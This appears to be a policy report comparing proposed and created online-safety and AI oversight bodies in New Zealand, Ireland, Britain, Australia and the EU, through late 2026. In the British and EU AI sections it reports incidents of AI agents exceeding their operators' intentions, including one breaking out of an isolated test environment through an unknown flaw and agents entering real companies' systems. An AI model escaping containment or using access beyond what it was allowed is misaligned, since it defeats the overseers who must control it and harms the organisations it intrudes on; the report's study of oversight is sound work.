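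In April 2013 the government accepted the new offence and the agency but gave the tribunal's work to the District Court. Cost was probably the main reason. In an impact statement that November, the New Zealand Ministry of Justice (2013) called both the agency and the tribunal novel and said their costs were hard to quantify. The government still kept the agency, so novelty cannot be the whole explanation. NetSafe already existed and could take on the agency's work, while a tribunal would have needed its own staff and procedures.

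Tech Liberty, a civil liberties group that opposed much of the plan as censorship, still thought the change was a step backwards because it doubted that the average District Court judge would understand the technology. A District Court judge would also have sat on the tribunal, so the main loss was specialisation. A few judges hearing every case alongside an expert would have learned faster than many judges who each heard one occasionally.

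The Harmful Digital Communications Act became law in July 2015, and NetSafe took up its role in November 2016, more than four years after the minister asked the commission to hurry. Under the act, a person must normally complain to NetSafe before applying to the court for an order. NetSafe can investigate, negotiate and persuade, but only the court can order the removal of material. The proposed tribunal's role therefore counts as given to an existing body, the court.

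### Two more New Zealand proposals

The New Zealand Law Commission's final report in March 2013 proposed a news media standards authority to replace the separate complaints bodies for newspapers, broadcasters and online publishers. Publishers could choose whether to join, but the commission wanted Parliament to reserve certain legal privileges of the news media, such as protections in court reporting, for members. The government declined the proposal that September because it saw no pressing need for change. Publishers had little reason to lobby for the authority, since they already had most of the privileges without joining.

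In June 2023 the Department of Internal Affairs proposed something much larger, a regulator at arm's length from ministers that would oversee codes of practice for social media and other large platforms. The consultation drew about 20,000 submissions, many of them form letters from campaigns worried about free speech. A new coalition government took office in November 2023, and in May 2024 the internal affairs minister, Brooke van Velden, stopped the work. She argued that harm was subjective and that the plan threatened free expression. The department had only just finished consulting, so there was no bill to withdraw or statutory body to abolish.

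In April 2026, the former judge David Harvey took up the idea in Breaking Views NZ's *A standalone proposal for the reform of media and communications regulation* (2026), proposing a single Media and Communications Authority with three divisions. He drew on the Law Commission's 2012 and 2013 work, the department's abandoned plan, and British, Australian and European law.

### Ireland's commissioner

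In September 2016 the Irish Law Reform Commission's *Harmful Communications and Digital Safety* (2016) recommended new criminal offences, such as posting intimate images without consent, and a statutory Digital Safety Commissioner modelled on the offices in Australia and New Zealand. The commissioner would promote online safety, especially among children, and publish a code of practice on how quickly and by what steps websites should take down harmful material. A complaint would go through up to four stages:

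1. The victim asks the social media site to remove the material.
2. If the site does not follow the code, the victim appeals to the commissioner.
3. The commissioner can direct the site to comply.
4. If the site still refuses, the commissioner can ask the Circuit Court for an order.

O'Dell (2016), in *Ireland*, called the commissioner the most important of the report's 32 recommendations. But the government split responsibility for the report between two departments, and the criminal law proposals advanced first. By December 2016 the justice minister had promised a bill along the lines of the commission's draft, according to a ministerial answer in the records of the Oireachtas (2017), the Irish parliament. The communications minister became responsible for the proposed commissioner.

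In February 2018 an opposition member, Donnchadh Ó Laoghaire, introduced a bill to create the office. Ministers did not oppose it, and the Dáil, the lower house, sent it to a committee while seven departments worked on an online safety action plan, according to the Oireachtas (2018). The new criminal offences became law in December 2020, also through an opposition member's bill, but there was still no commissioner.

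### What European law changed

In November 2018 the European Union extended its Audiovisual Media Services Directive, which sets common rules for television, to video-sharing platforms such as YouTube. Member states had to have an independent regulator and ensure that these platforms protected children from harmful videos and everyone from incitement to violence or hatred. The country where a platform has its European base generally regulates it. Several of the largest platforms had theirs in Dublin, so Ireland had to regulate them for the whole EU.

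In 2016 the Law Reform Commission noted that its proposals could have effects abroad because so many multinationals had a presence in Ireland, and it expected regional or global agreements to settle some of the cross-border questions (Keena, *Revenge porn could be made criminal offence under proposal*).

In 2019 the government held a single consultation on regulating harmful online content and implementing the directive. In its submission, the Ombudsman for Children's Office (2019) noted that a commissioner had been part of discussions of children's online safety since the 2016 report. Combining the two subjects meant that ministers could no longer leave the proposal with a committee, because Ireland had a legal duty to regulate the platforms. It also changed the design of the proposed body. Because the directive covers broadcasters, streaming services and video platforms, the government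 decided to replace the Broadcasting Authority of Ireland with a larger media regulator and make the online safety commissioner one of its members.

Ireland's Online Safety and Media Regulation Act became law in December 2022. The new regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, opened in March 2023 with Niamh Hodnett as the first Online Safety Commissioner. Ireland had missed the EU directive's deadline of September 2020 by more than two years, and in February 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ordered it to pay €2.5 million. Even so, the deadline probably made the plan hard to abandon. The coalition that took office after Ireland's 2020 general election carried on with the outgoing government's draft, whereas New Zealand's new government in 2023 had no outside obligation and dropped the plan it inherited.

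EU law has also limited what the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, can do. The Digital Services Act, a 2022 EU regulation on online platforms, applies directly in every member state and leaves little room for national rules on the same subjects. The European Commission itself supervises how the largest platforms handle systemic risks, such as harm to minors. Coimisiún na Meán coordinates enforcement in Ireland and has its own binding Online Safety Code for video platforms based there. X challenged the code in the Irish High Court, arguing among other things that it conflicted with EU law, and lost in July 2025.

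The victim's right of appeal took longer than any other part of the 2016 proposal. The 2022 act allows for a scheme to handle individual complaints but left the regulator to introduce it in stages. Meanwhile, the Digital Services Act lets users take a platform's decision to a certified dispute body, one of which is in Dublin, but the platform does not have to accept the result. For someone who wants one abusive post removed, this is weaker than the commissioner's direction and court order that the Law Reform Commission proposed. However, the regulator can fine a company up to €20 million or 10% of its turnover, which the commission had not suggested. The body counts as created as proposed, because Ireland has a statutory commissioner with a binding code, but with a reservation about individual appeals.

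### Britain's Digital Authority

The UK House of Lords Communications Committee's *Regulating in a digital world*, published in March 2019, was mainly about the regulators themselves. About a dozen British regulators had some responsibility for companies such as Facebook and Google, but none had complete oversight, according to ITPro's *Lords demand 'digital supervisor' to govern tech regulation*. Witnesses told the committee that regulators' responsibilities overlapped, and that there were problems no regulator considered its responsibility.

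The committee proposed a Digital Authority to coordinate the regulators. Its chair, Lord Gilbert, told ITPro that the authority was "not yet another regulator". The authority could instruct a regulator to deal with a specific problem, and if no regulator had the necessary powers, it would advise the government and Parliament to create them. It would also watch for emerging risks and build technical expertise. Its board would have an independent chair and include both independent members and the chief executives of the relevant regulators. The authority would report to a Cabinet Office minister and, every three months, to a new joint committee of both Houses.

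Some regulators were sympathetic. The Information Commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, had suggested a body to scan for new trends and help coordinate regulators. An Ofcom director said regulators already had ways of working together but an overarching body had "real attractions". The digital minister, Margot James, agreed that scanning for new trends was important and said her department already had a team doing it.

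The committee left several weaknesses in the authority's design unresolved. Acts of Parliament give Ofcom and the Information Commissioner their duties, and both are meant to decide cases independently of ministers, so letting the authority tell them which problems to address would have required legislation. The committee wanted the authority to be independent of government but also to report to a minister at the centre of government. The authority's members would have included the heads of the regulators it instructed. These weaknesses could probably have been fixed, but they made the authority harder to create than its modest description suggested.

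Ministers never created the Digital Authority that the Lords communications committee recommended in 2019. In July 2020 Ofcom, the Information Commissioner's Office and the Competition and Markets Authority set up the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, and the Financial Conduct Authority joined as a full member in 2021. The forum publishes a joint annual work plan, pools expertise and tries to stop its members giving companies conflicting instructions. For instance, Ofcom and the Information Commissioner have issued joint statements on how online safety duties fit with privacy law. In December 2021 the Lords committee recommended giving the forum a statutory footing and an independent chair, but the government left it voluntary.

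The Digital Authority counts as refused, although the forum does a good part of the coordinating work at little cost. The forum cannot direct its members, and nobody there has the job of telling Parliament about problems that fall between their remits, which was the committee's main reason for wanting the authority.

### The choice of Ofcom

Who should enforce online safety rules was a separate question. The Lords committee had itself wanted Ofcom to enforce a duty of care on online services, a general duty to protect users from foreseeable harm. So had Lorna Woods and William Perrin, who developed the idea for the Carnegie UK Trust. In an April 2019 white paper, the government proposed such a duty and asked whether a new or existing body should enforce it. It said in February 2020 that it was inclined to choose Ofcom and confirmed the choice in December.

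The government argued that Ofcom had experience of balancing the protection of audiences against free speech, that it knew many of the companies, and that another regulator would fragment the system further. Another argument was speed, because a new organisation would have needed to recruit its leaders and staff before it could start. The case against was that Ofcom had always regulated a limited number of British broadcasters and telecoms companies, most of which wanted to stay on good terms with it. The Online Safety Act would cover more than 100,000 services, many of them run from abroad by people with no interest in a relationship with a British regulator. The Act would also add to the work of an organisation that already dealt with television, radio, post and the radio spectrum.

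Although Britain chose an existing regulator, Ofcom, Parliament did not pass the Online Safety Act until October 2023, four and a half years after the white paper. Ofcom used that time to prepare. It had been regulating UK-based video platforms since November 2020, under British rules that implemented the same European directive as Ireland's act, and it hired hundreds of people for online safety before the bill passed. It published its first draft codes two weeks after the act became law.

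Companies' duties on illegal content took effect in March 2025, 17 months after the act. Ministers laid the codes on protecting children before Parliament in April, with an explanatory memorandum in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Online Safety Act* (2025), and the codes took effect in July. Ireland's new regulator adopted its main code 19 months after opening, and the detailed parts became binding on platforms in July 2025, 28 months after the regulator opened. Ofcom was faster even though its rules are longer and cover many more kinds of service, but it had almost three years' notice.

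Ofcom's record on enforcing the Online Safety Act is mixed. The most visible change came in July 2025, when major pornography sites introduced age checks for British users. Parliament had legislated for such checks in 2017, but the government abandoned the scheme in October 2019 after giving the job to the British Board of Film Classification. Ofcom's first fines under the act went to small or obscure services. It fined the message board 4chan £20,000 in October 2025 for not answering its questions, and the pornography company AVS Group £1 million that December for inadequate age checks. 4chan refused to pay and sued Ofcom in an American court.

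By early 2026 Ofcom had not fined any of the largest platforms under the act. It had fined TikTok £1.875 million in 2024 under the older video rules for giving the regulator inaccurate information. In January 2026 it opened an investigation into X after the platform's chatbot, Grok, produced sexualised images of real people. The Molly Rose Foundation, a charity named after a 14-year-old who died after seeing large amounts of self-harm material online, thinks Ofcom's codes are too cautious. American officials and some of the companies think the act goes too far.

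A new regulator would have faced most of the same difficulties. 4chan objects to British jurisdiction, so its objection would apply to any British body. Ofcom's head start is fairly good evidence for choosing it, but the enforcement record is too short to show whether its habits as a broadcasting regulator have made it timid with large platforms. Ministers later relied on existing regulators for AI as well.

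### Australia's small beginning

The Australian office began as an election commitment, according to the explanatory memorandum for the Parliament of Australia's *Enhancing Online Safety for Children Bill 2014* (2014). Its scope was deliberately narrow. The Department of Communications' *Enhancing Online Safety for Children* (2014), the impact statement for the bill, covered how to get cyberbullying material off social media quickly, how to deal with the people who posted it, and how to check the quality of safety programmes in schools. The Office of Impact Analysis records an estimated regulatory cost of only A$0.43 million a year.

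The Australian bill put a Children's e-Safety Commissioner inside the existing media regulator, the Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA). According to the Parliament of Australia's *Bills Digest no. 78 2014–15*, the commissioner would be an independent statutory officer, and the bill was the first to bring specific regulation of cyberbullying before the federal Parliament. The Conversation's *Full response from a spokesperson for Mitch Fifield* describes a two-tier scheme in which companies in the first tier cooperated voluntarily and those in the second had to obey legal notices or risk civil penalties.

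The office opened in July 2015. Since then, Parliament has kept adding to its work:

| Year | Addition |
|---|---|
| 2017 | Online safety for all Australians, not only children |
| 2018 | Penalties for sharing intimate images without consent |
| 2019 | Notices about videos of terrorism, murder and other extreme violence, after the Christchurch mosque attacks |
| 2022 | Serious online abuse of adults, mandatory industry codes, and reports from companies on how they meet basic safety expectations |
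| 2025 | A minimum age of 16 for social media accounts |
| 2026 | A duty of care for online services |

Each addition was easier to justify because the office already existed. When the government extended the remit in 2017, the communications minister, Mitch Fifield (2017), said the staff had expertise in all areas of online safety "which should be put to good use". In 2023 the government raised the office's core funding from about A$10 million to A$42.5 million a year.

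Starting small helped Australia's office. Few politicians would oppose protecting children from bullies, the cost was trivial, and the main platforms could cooperate without much inconvenience. ACMA supplied staff and premises. By the time governments wanted tougher rules, the office had a public profile and thousands of complainants, and companies were used to dealing with it. The office was little more than a year old when Ireland's commission took it as a model.

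Bodies that start small do not always grow. NetSafe had a similar job in New Zealand, but it has remained a complaints body, and when ministers wanted a platform regulator in 2023, they planned a separate one. The difference is probably that Australia's commissioner had some statutory powers over companies from the start, which Parliament could extend by amending an act, while NetSafe had none. Britain's Data Protection Registrar, who started with a tiny staff in 1984, also had statutory powers, and that office has grown too. An inquiry considering this approach should therefore focus more on the kind of power a body starts with than on its initial size.

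### The Australian regulator's unfinished structure

Although the office's powers have grown, it still sits inside ACMA, which cannot tell the commissioner how to use them. The Australian Government's *Report of the Statutory Review of the Online Safety Act 2021* (2025), by the consumer protection expert Delia Rickard, explains that this is difficult because the commissioner's staff are ACMA employees and ACMA's chair is legally answerable for how the office spends its money. The chair has delegated much of this authority, but a new chair would have to renegotiate the arrangement.

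Lynelle Briggs had raised the problem in an earlier review in 2018. She recommended moving the office into the communications department, then reconsidering after three years whether to create a separate agency. The government supported this in principle but never did it. Rickard disagreed with the first step because a unit inside a department might still lack full independence.

Rickard recommended replacing the single commissioner with an Online Safety Commission. It would start with a chair, a deputy chair and one commissioner, and could grow to nine members. Members would decide major questions together, such as whether a company had breached its duty of care or whether to go to court, while staff would continue to send urgent removal requests. Rickard relied partly on advice from the OECD, which favours several decision-makers where regulators must use a lot of judgement, where consistency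 over time matters, or where industry or politicians may pressure a single decision-maker.

Julie Inman Grant, the commissioner since 2017, had recently experienced that pressure. In April 2024 she ordered X to remove videos of a stabbing in a Sydney church. X hid them only from users in Australia, the Federal Court refused to extend an order requiring it to do more, and she dropped the case in June. X's owner, Elon Musk, attacked her by name, and she received threats. A commission would not have improved the legal case, but its members would have shared responsibility for bringing it. In the 1980s British ministers had preferred a single data protection registrar, partly because one would be faster and cheaper. Rickard's division of labour deals reasonably well with the concern about speed but not the one about cost, and she accepted that a separate agency would be more expensive at first.

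The government replied in April 2026, more than a year after it published the review. In the Australian Government's *Government Response to the Independent Review of the Online Safety Act 2021* (2026), it said that it intended to implement or further consider 64 of the 67 recommendations. That total is generous. The government fully supported 21, supported 20 "in principle" and merely noted 23, which by its own definition means that it had not decided. Its answers on the regulator itself were mostly cautious:

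| Recommendation | Answer |
|---|---|
| A commission of three members, able to grow to nine | Supported in principle |
| Adequate money, lawyers and technology | Supported |
| Later, a separate agency outside ACMA | Noted |
| A charge on industry to pay for regulation | Noted |
| Consider licensing major services as a condition of operating | Not supported |
| At the next review, consider one regulator for all online harms | Noted |

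The government said only that licensing would be a significant change to regulation across government. It responded to the proposal for a single regulator by pointing to the Digital Platform Regulators Forum, in which the online safety, competition, media and privacy regulators have shared information since 2022. Rickard had already examined the forum and found its work valuable, but its members take part voluntarily, receive no funding for it and cannot bind one another. In Australia, as in Britain, such a forum gave ministers a way to put off deciding on a larger body.

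The new powers advanced much faster than the new structure. In August 2026 a Senate committee backed a bill to strengthen the commissioner's authority and raise penalties on major platforms (So, 2026, *Senate committee backs bill boosting eSafety commissioner authority*). On 8 September the government announced its model for a duty of care. *Digital Duty of Care Model for Online Safety* (Office of Impact Analysis, 2026) cited the review's finding that Australia's rules had not kept up with changes online. Parliament passed the duty of care bill on 25 November after the government made a deal with the Greens (So, 2026, *Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation*). The legislation requires platforms to let users switch off recommendation algorithms and raises the maximum penalty to 5% of global revenue.

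The law is also meant to let people sue a platform whose design has harmed them. Academics quoted by So welcomed this because victims would no longer depend solely on the commissioner to act. Such lawsuits may also reduce the pressure on the commissioner's office, although early cases will probably be slow and expensive.

Rickard had wanted the commission introduced with the duty of care, since the duty would require harder judgements than removing individual posts does. *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee, 2026) does not list a new structure for the regulator among the bill's key provisions. The government may still create one. In October, McConvey (2026) reported in *Australia could make eSafety a committee to handle enforcement for Duty of* that several people could take over the role, and described Inman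 Grant as the outgoing commissioner. Her departure removes one practical obstacle, because ministers can now change the post without displacing her.

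## AI oversight bodies proposed in Britain, Australia and the European Union

Australia's online safety office began with a few statutory powers that Parliament could later extend. For AI, Britain and Australia instead set up expert bodies by ministerial decision and left legislation for later. The European Union passed a law giving powers over AI companies to the European Commission instead of the separate agency that the European Parliament had asked for in 2017.

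### Britain's first proposals

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016) called for a standing advisory Commission on Artificial Intelligence at the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science. The commission's job would include developing principles to govern AI, according to HSF Kramer's *Back to the future* (2016). The committee's acting chair, Tania Mathias, thought it was too soon for sector-wide rules but wanted ethical and legal scrutiny to begin at once, according to Business Insider's *The UK is totally unprepared for our robot future, MPs warn*. The government replied in January 2017 and did not set up the commission.

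In June 2017 the Royal Society and the British Academy made a broader proposal for a new independent body to steward the whole framework for managing and using data (Royal Society, *New governance needed for data use in 21st century*, 2017). Bristows' *Data Management and Use* (2017) lists three functions the academies considered necessary: anticipating and monitoring developments, setting standards, and ensuring adequate arrangements for enforcement and remedies.

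### The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation

The British government announced a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation in its budget of 22 November 2017. In a joint response to the consultation on its role, the British Academy and Royal Society said the plans matched many of their own aspirations. The centre would advise ministers and lead public debate but have no part in enforcement. Margot James, then the digital minister, told MPs that it was "not a new regulator", according to a copy of the debate on Streetguide. She also said the centre had to be totally independent of government to become the world-leading authority ministers wanted.

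In its June 2018 consultation, the UK government agreed that a statutory footing was critical to the centre's long-term capacity, independence and authority, and promised to seek one "as soon as possible". The promise was more conditional by November, when the *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation government response to consultation* said that legislation would come "at the earliest appropriate opportunity", subject to approvals and parliamentary time.

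The government never passed legislation to put the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation on a statutory footing. Brexit took up much of Parliament's time until early 2020, which fairly excuses the first two years of delay but not the later ones. The centre did some useful work as an advisory body. In 2020 it recommended that public bodies disclose how they use algorithms in significant decisions about people, and the government published a standard for doing so the following year. But in 2023 ministers let the centre's outside advisory board lapse, and in February 2024 they renamed the centre the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, a team inside the technology department.

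None of this required a vote in Parliament. The centre counts as created in a weaker form than the academies proposed and later closed, because a departmental team without an outside board is not the body ministers had promised.

### The advice against an AI regulator

In February 2020 the Committee on Standards in Public Life, which advises the prime minister on ethics in public office, concluded in *Artificial Intelligence and Public Standards* that Britain did not need a dedicated AI regulator. Its main reason was that AI raises different problems in policing, medicine or welfare, so every regulator would have to learn to deal with AI in its own field. A separate AI regulator would not spare the others that work, and could blur who was responsible.

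The argument is strong for AI that a hospital or police force uses for a particular task. It fits frontier AI less well, because the developer of a general-purpose model does not belong to any one regulated sector and many of the risks arise before anyone uses the model for a particular task. It would be unfair to blame the committee for this, since it was studying the public sector almost three years before the first widely used chatbots built on such models appeared.

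The committee thought existing regulators would need help. It wanted the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation to become an independent statutory body that would advise regulators and the government and identify gaps in regulation. Ministers followed only the part of this advice that required no legislation. In March 2023 the government published a white paper that left AI to existing regulators under five general principles, with a coordinating team in the technology department.

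### The AI Security Institute

In April 2023 the British government announced a taskforce on frontier AI, the most capable models, with £100 million in initial funding. That November, at the Bletchley Park summit of governments and AI companies, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, which was to test advanced models, before release if possible, and advise the government on the risks. No official inquiry had proposed the institute, and Parliament passed no law to create it.

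The institute quickly became one of the strongest technical teams in any government, and now has more than 100 technical specialists. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before release, and count ten other countries that have set up similar organisations. They also point out that it cannot compel a company to share a model. It depends on the goodwill of the developers, most of them foreign.

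That goodwill became less certain in 2026. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a written statement to Parliament, the AI minister said that the government had spent several weeks working with the companies and the US government to keep the institute's access to models before release (Narayan, 2026). The talks succeeded, and the institute began testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. But the institute cannot count on keeping this access if it has to negotiate for it, partly with a foreign government.

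Because the institute has no statute, ministers have also been free to change the institute itself. In February 2025 the Labour government renamed it the AI Security Institute and said that it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Parliament had no say in these changes. In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, spread responsibility for technology across government (Ball, 2026, *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*). He abolished the technology department, which had housed the institute. Seven weeks later ministers admitted that parts of the old department had not yet been reassigned, according to *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* (Koopman, 2026). At the end of November the institute's website still described it as part of the abolished department.

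The reorganisation does not seem to have harmed the institute much, and Burnham has treated the institute as important. On 29 November its directors wrote to him about the growing risks. He had the letter published the next day and offered the institute's expertise to other countries. But its position depends on having a prime minister who values it.

### Promises to legislate

Labour won the 2024 election with a manifesto promise of binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models. That November the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said the government would put the companies' voluntary testing agreements into law and make the institute a body at arm's length from ministers. A year later a minister told the Lords the government could not confirm the timing of any such bill, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2025). Asked again in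 July 2026, a minister pointed to a planned bill on regulation for growth and to the institute's work, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

Incidents over the summer then made the question more urgent. *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), the minister's statement of 7 September, described AI agents going beyond what their operators intended. In one case, an agent used a previously unknown flaw to break out of an isolated test environment. OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI Security Institute had all reported incidents. The institute, which had given its own agents internet access, stopped the work, investigated itself and published the results.

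A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill with a new statutory oversight regime, according to The News International's *UK Parliament urges comprehensive AI bill to tackle human rights threats* (2026). On 18 November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identified ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for AI safety. The gaps include:

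- No statutory power to obtain access to models.
- No independent verification of companies' safety claims.
- No mandatory reporting of incidents.
- No power to restrict or halt the deployment of a model.

The committee praised the institute but stressed that it was not a regulator. The committee said voluntary cooperation did not guarantee early access, disclosure of incidents, or action when the company and the public testers disagreed about whether a model was safe. By convention the government should reply within two months, so its answer is due in January 2027.

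Ministers have sent mixed signals. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* on 12 October, Narayan (2026) promised to "legislate wherever necessary". He compared the present with 1833, when Britain appointed its first four factory inspectors because earlier laws protecting child workers had achieved little without anyone to enforce them. The comparison is a good argument for expert institutions, but the Factory Act of 1833 also gave the inspectors the right to enter mills, a power the institute's experts lack.

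On 30 November Burnham announced a cabinet committee on AI and said he would seek an international agreement during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. He asked companies to be transparent and to work with the institute, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a law requiring independent testing of frontier models. He argued that most frontier development takes place in the United States and China, and that Britain could lose access to the technology if it legislated alone, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026).

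*Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) provides some evidence on the size of that risk. It cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States. The EU had an AI law and Britain did not, so the difference of four percentage points is a rough upper estimate of the law's effect. That effect is real, but far smaller than being cut off from new models. However, most of those releases probably came before the EU could fine anyone, so the figures are weak evidence of how companies will react to enforcement.

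### Bills before Parliament in December 2026

The government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which mainly concerns essential services such as hospitals, energy and water, comes closest to regulating frontier developers. On 19 October the government tabled an amendment on AI, and accounts of it differ. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, it would help the government understand AI security incidents and prevent repeats, with detailed rules and a consultation to follow. Smith, who opposes the clause, thinks it would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models, and penalise those that refused. The clause could cover a developer if, for example, an energy company relied on its model.

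The two accounts are compatible, because a broad power can have a modest stated purpose. If Smith's reading is right, the clause is in tension with Reynolds's argument that a British law would put access at risk. It would also be a good example of ministers using a bill already likely to pass to obtain powers they were unwilling to seek in a separate AI act. But the clause would apply to developers only as suppliers to essential services, and it would not by itself give the AI Security Institute a statutory basis. At the end of November the bill had not become law.

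Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative backbench peer, introduced a bill in November 2023 to create an AI Authority that would keep sector regulators aligned and look for gaps between them, according to Computing's *Artificial Intelligence regulation bill introduced in House of Lords*. The proposed body resembled the Digital Authority that a Lords committee had proposed in 2019. The bill fell at the 2024 election. He introduced it again in March 2025, but UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* (2025) records no stage after its formal first reading.

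In September 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced an Artificial Superintelligence Bill, which would ban the development, deployment and operation of such systems. More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Burnham to support it (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The government said the bill was not the right approach. Backbench bills seldom pass against the government's wishes, so this one is unlikely to create an oversight body soon. Such bills can still change the alternatives ministers face, as Enoch Powell's embryo bill did in 1985.

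### Australia's AI safety commissioner

The Australian Human Rights Commission, a statutory body that is independent of ministers, published the final report of a three-year project on human rights and technology in May 2021. The human rights commissioner, Edward Santow, led the work. Among the report's 38 recommendations was an AI Safety Commissioner, an independent statutory office with four main tasks:

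- Help existing regulators build the technical skills to deal with AI in their own fields.
- Monitor and investigate trends in the use of AI, especially where human rights were at risk.
- Give policymakers independent expert advice.
- Publish guidance for government and business on complying with the law.

The commissioner would have given independent expert support to sector regulators, who would have been in charge. It would not have licensed AI systems or fined companies. Britain's Committee on Standards in Public Life had recommended a similar design a year earlier. Ministers should have found the proposal fairly easy to accept, since it would have cost little and given companies hardly any new obligations.

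Australia's Coalition government did not adopt the Human Rights Commission's 2021 recommendation for an AI Safety Commissioner. Two weeks before the Commission's report came out, the government's budget had funded a National AI Centre, mainly to help businesses adopt the technology. The Labour government elected in 2022 consulted several times on AI rules. In September 2024 it proposed mandatory safeguards for high-risk uses, and one of its three options for introducing them was an economy-wide AI act with a regulator to enforce it. The government dropped that approach in its National AI Plan of December 2025 and relied on existing laws and regulators.

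In November 2025, a week before the plan, ministers announced an Australian AI Safety Institute with A$29.9 million in funding, to start work in early 2026. It would sit within the industry department, test and monitor advanced AI, and share its findings with regulators. This work covers much of the commissioner's first two tasks, but the institute would not be an independent office, which was the reason for proposing a statutory commissioner. The institute also resulted more from international commitments than from the 2021 report, because Australia had agreed at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 to work towards such a body.

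For now, the proposal counts as created in weaker form, with that reservation about its origins. The ten-year period runs until 2031, so a later government could still create the office. The AI institute lacks even the legal powers over companies that Australia's online safety office had when it began.

### The European agency that became an office

On 16 February 2017 the European Parliament voted by 396 to 123 for a resolution on civil law rules for robots, based on a report by the Luxembourg MEP Mady Delvaux. Most of the press coverage concerned its suggestion that the most sophisticated robots might one day have the legal status of "electronic persons". The resolution also asked the European Commission to consider creating a European agency for robotics and AI, which would provide technical, ethical and regulatory expertise to the EU and its member states. Normally only the Commission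 can propose EU legislation, and it did not propose an agency.

The European Commission's draft AI Act of April 2021 left most enforcement to national authorities, with a board of their representatives to coordinate them. The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 strengthened the case for a central body, because it made little sense for 27 countries to examine the same few general-purpose models separately. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for amendments that would have created an AI Office as an independent EU body with its own legal personality, though its role would have been mostly to coordinate and advise.

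The final act, which became law in 2024, kept the name "AI Office" but did not make the office independent. The Commission had already set it up within its digital department by its own decision of January 2024. The act gives the Commission the exclusive power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models and requires it to entrust the work to the office. References to the AI Office in the act are legally references to the Commission. The 2017 proposal therefore counts as one whose role was given to an existing body.

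There were reasonable arguments for giving this role to the Commission instead of a new agency. EU case law going back to 1958 limits how much discretion legislators can give an agency, while the Commission has fined companies under competition law for decades. An agency would also have needed its own management, budget and headquarters before it could start. But the Commission is less independent than an agency would have been, because it also negotiates trade with the United States, home to most of the companies it supervises, and promotes the European AI industry. An agency would have faced those pressures too, but its director would have had less reason to weigh them in each case.

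### The Commission's powers and their first use

The act's duties for makers of general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. For the first year the Commission could not enforce these duties. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to:

- Demand documents and information from a developer.
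- Evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and require access to it, including to its source code.
- Order a developer to comply or to reduce a systemic risk, and if necessary restrict, withdraw or recall a model from the EU market.
- Fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The fines also apply to a company that refuses access or supplies false information. Companies whose models were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

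The summer's incidents were the first test of the Commission's powers. The Next Web reported in October, citing Euronews, that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. The Commission has issued no fines or orders under these powers.

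An investigation may depend on whether an exemption applies. The act does not cover research, testing or development before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that it therefore does not cover the incidents. The exemption excludes testing in real-world conditions, so the Commission could argue that it does not protect the developer of an agent that got into a real company's systems. But the developers had not meant to test their agents on those companies, and the act's definition of real-world testing seems to describe deliberate trials. The Commission would have a stronger case if the model was already on sale, because the duty to reduce systemic risk would then apply to its developer.

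### What the statute adds

| | UK AI Security Institute | Australian AI Safety Institute | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Ministers' decision, 2023 | Ministers' decision, 2025 | Commission decision, 2024, with enforcement powers in the AI Act |
| Access to models | By agreement with companies | By agreement with companies | The Commission can demand it |
| Penalty for refusing | None | None | Fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
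| Who can close it | Ministers | Ministers | The Commission, but it would still have to enforce the act |

The power to demand access matters most when a company has something to hide or has fallen out with the government. When relations are good, voluntary access may well work better. Companies have let the British institute test models before release, and they might be more guarded with a body that could fine them. In the EU, the Commission can evaluate a model only after consulting the board of national representatives, and only when the information it has requested is insufficient or when it is investigating systemic risks.

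The European Commission could merge or rename the AI Office at any time, much as British ministers did with the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. It would still have to supervise general-purpose AI models, because only the EU's legislators can remove that duty. In Britain and Australia, closing the oversight body would also end the duty.

Speed is a clear advantage of creating a body by executive decision. Britain's institute opened about six months after the government announced the taskforce, and was testing models while EU legislators were still negotiating the AI Act. The Commission's enforcement powers took effect more than five years after it published the draft act. A country can also start with an expert body and legislate later, as Britain did with fertility clinics. The British government promised in 2024 to give the AI Security Institute, now three years old, a statutory basis,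 but it has not yet introduced a bill to do so.

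## Proposals for an AI regulator in the United States

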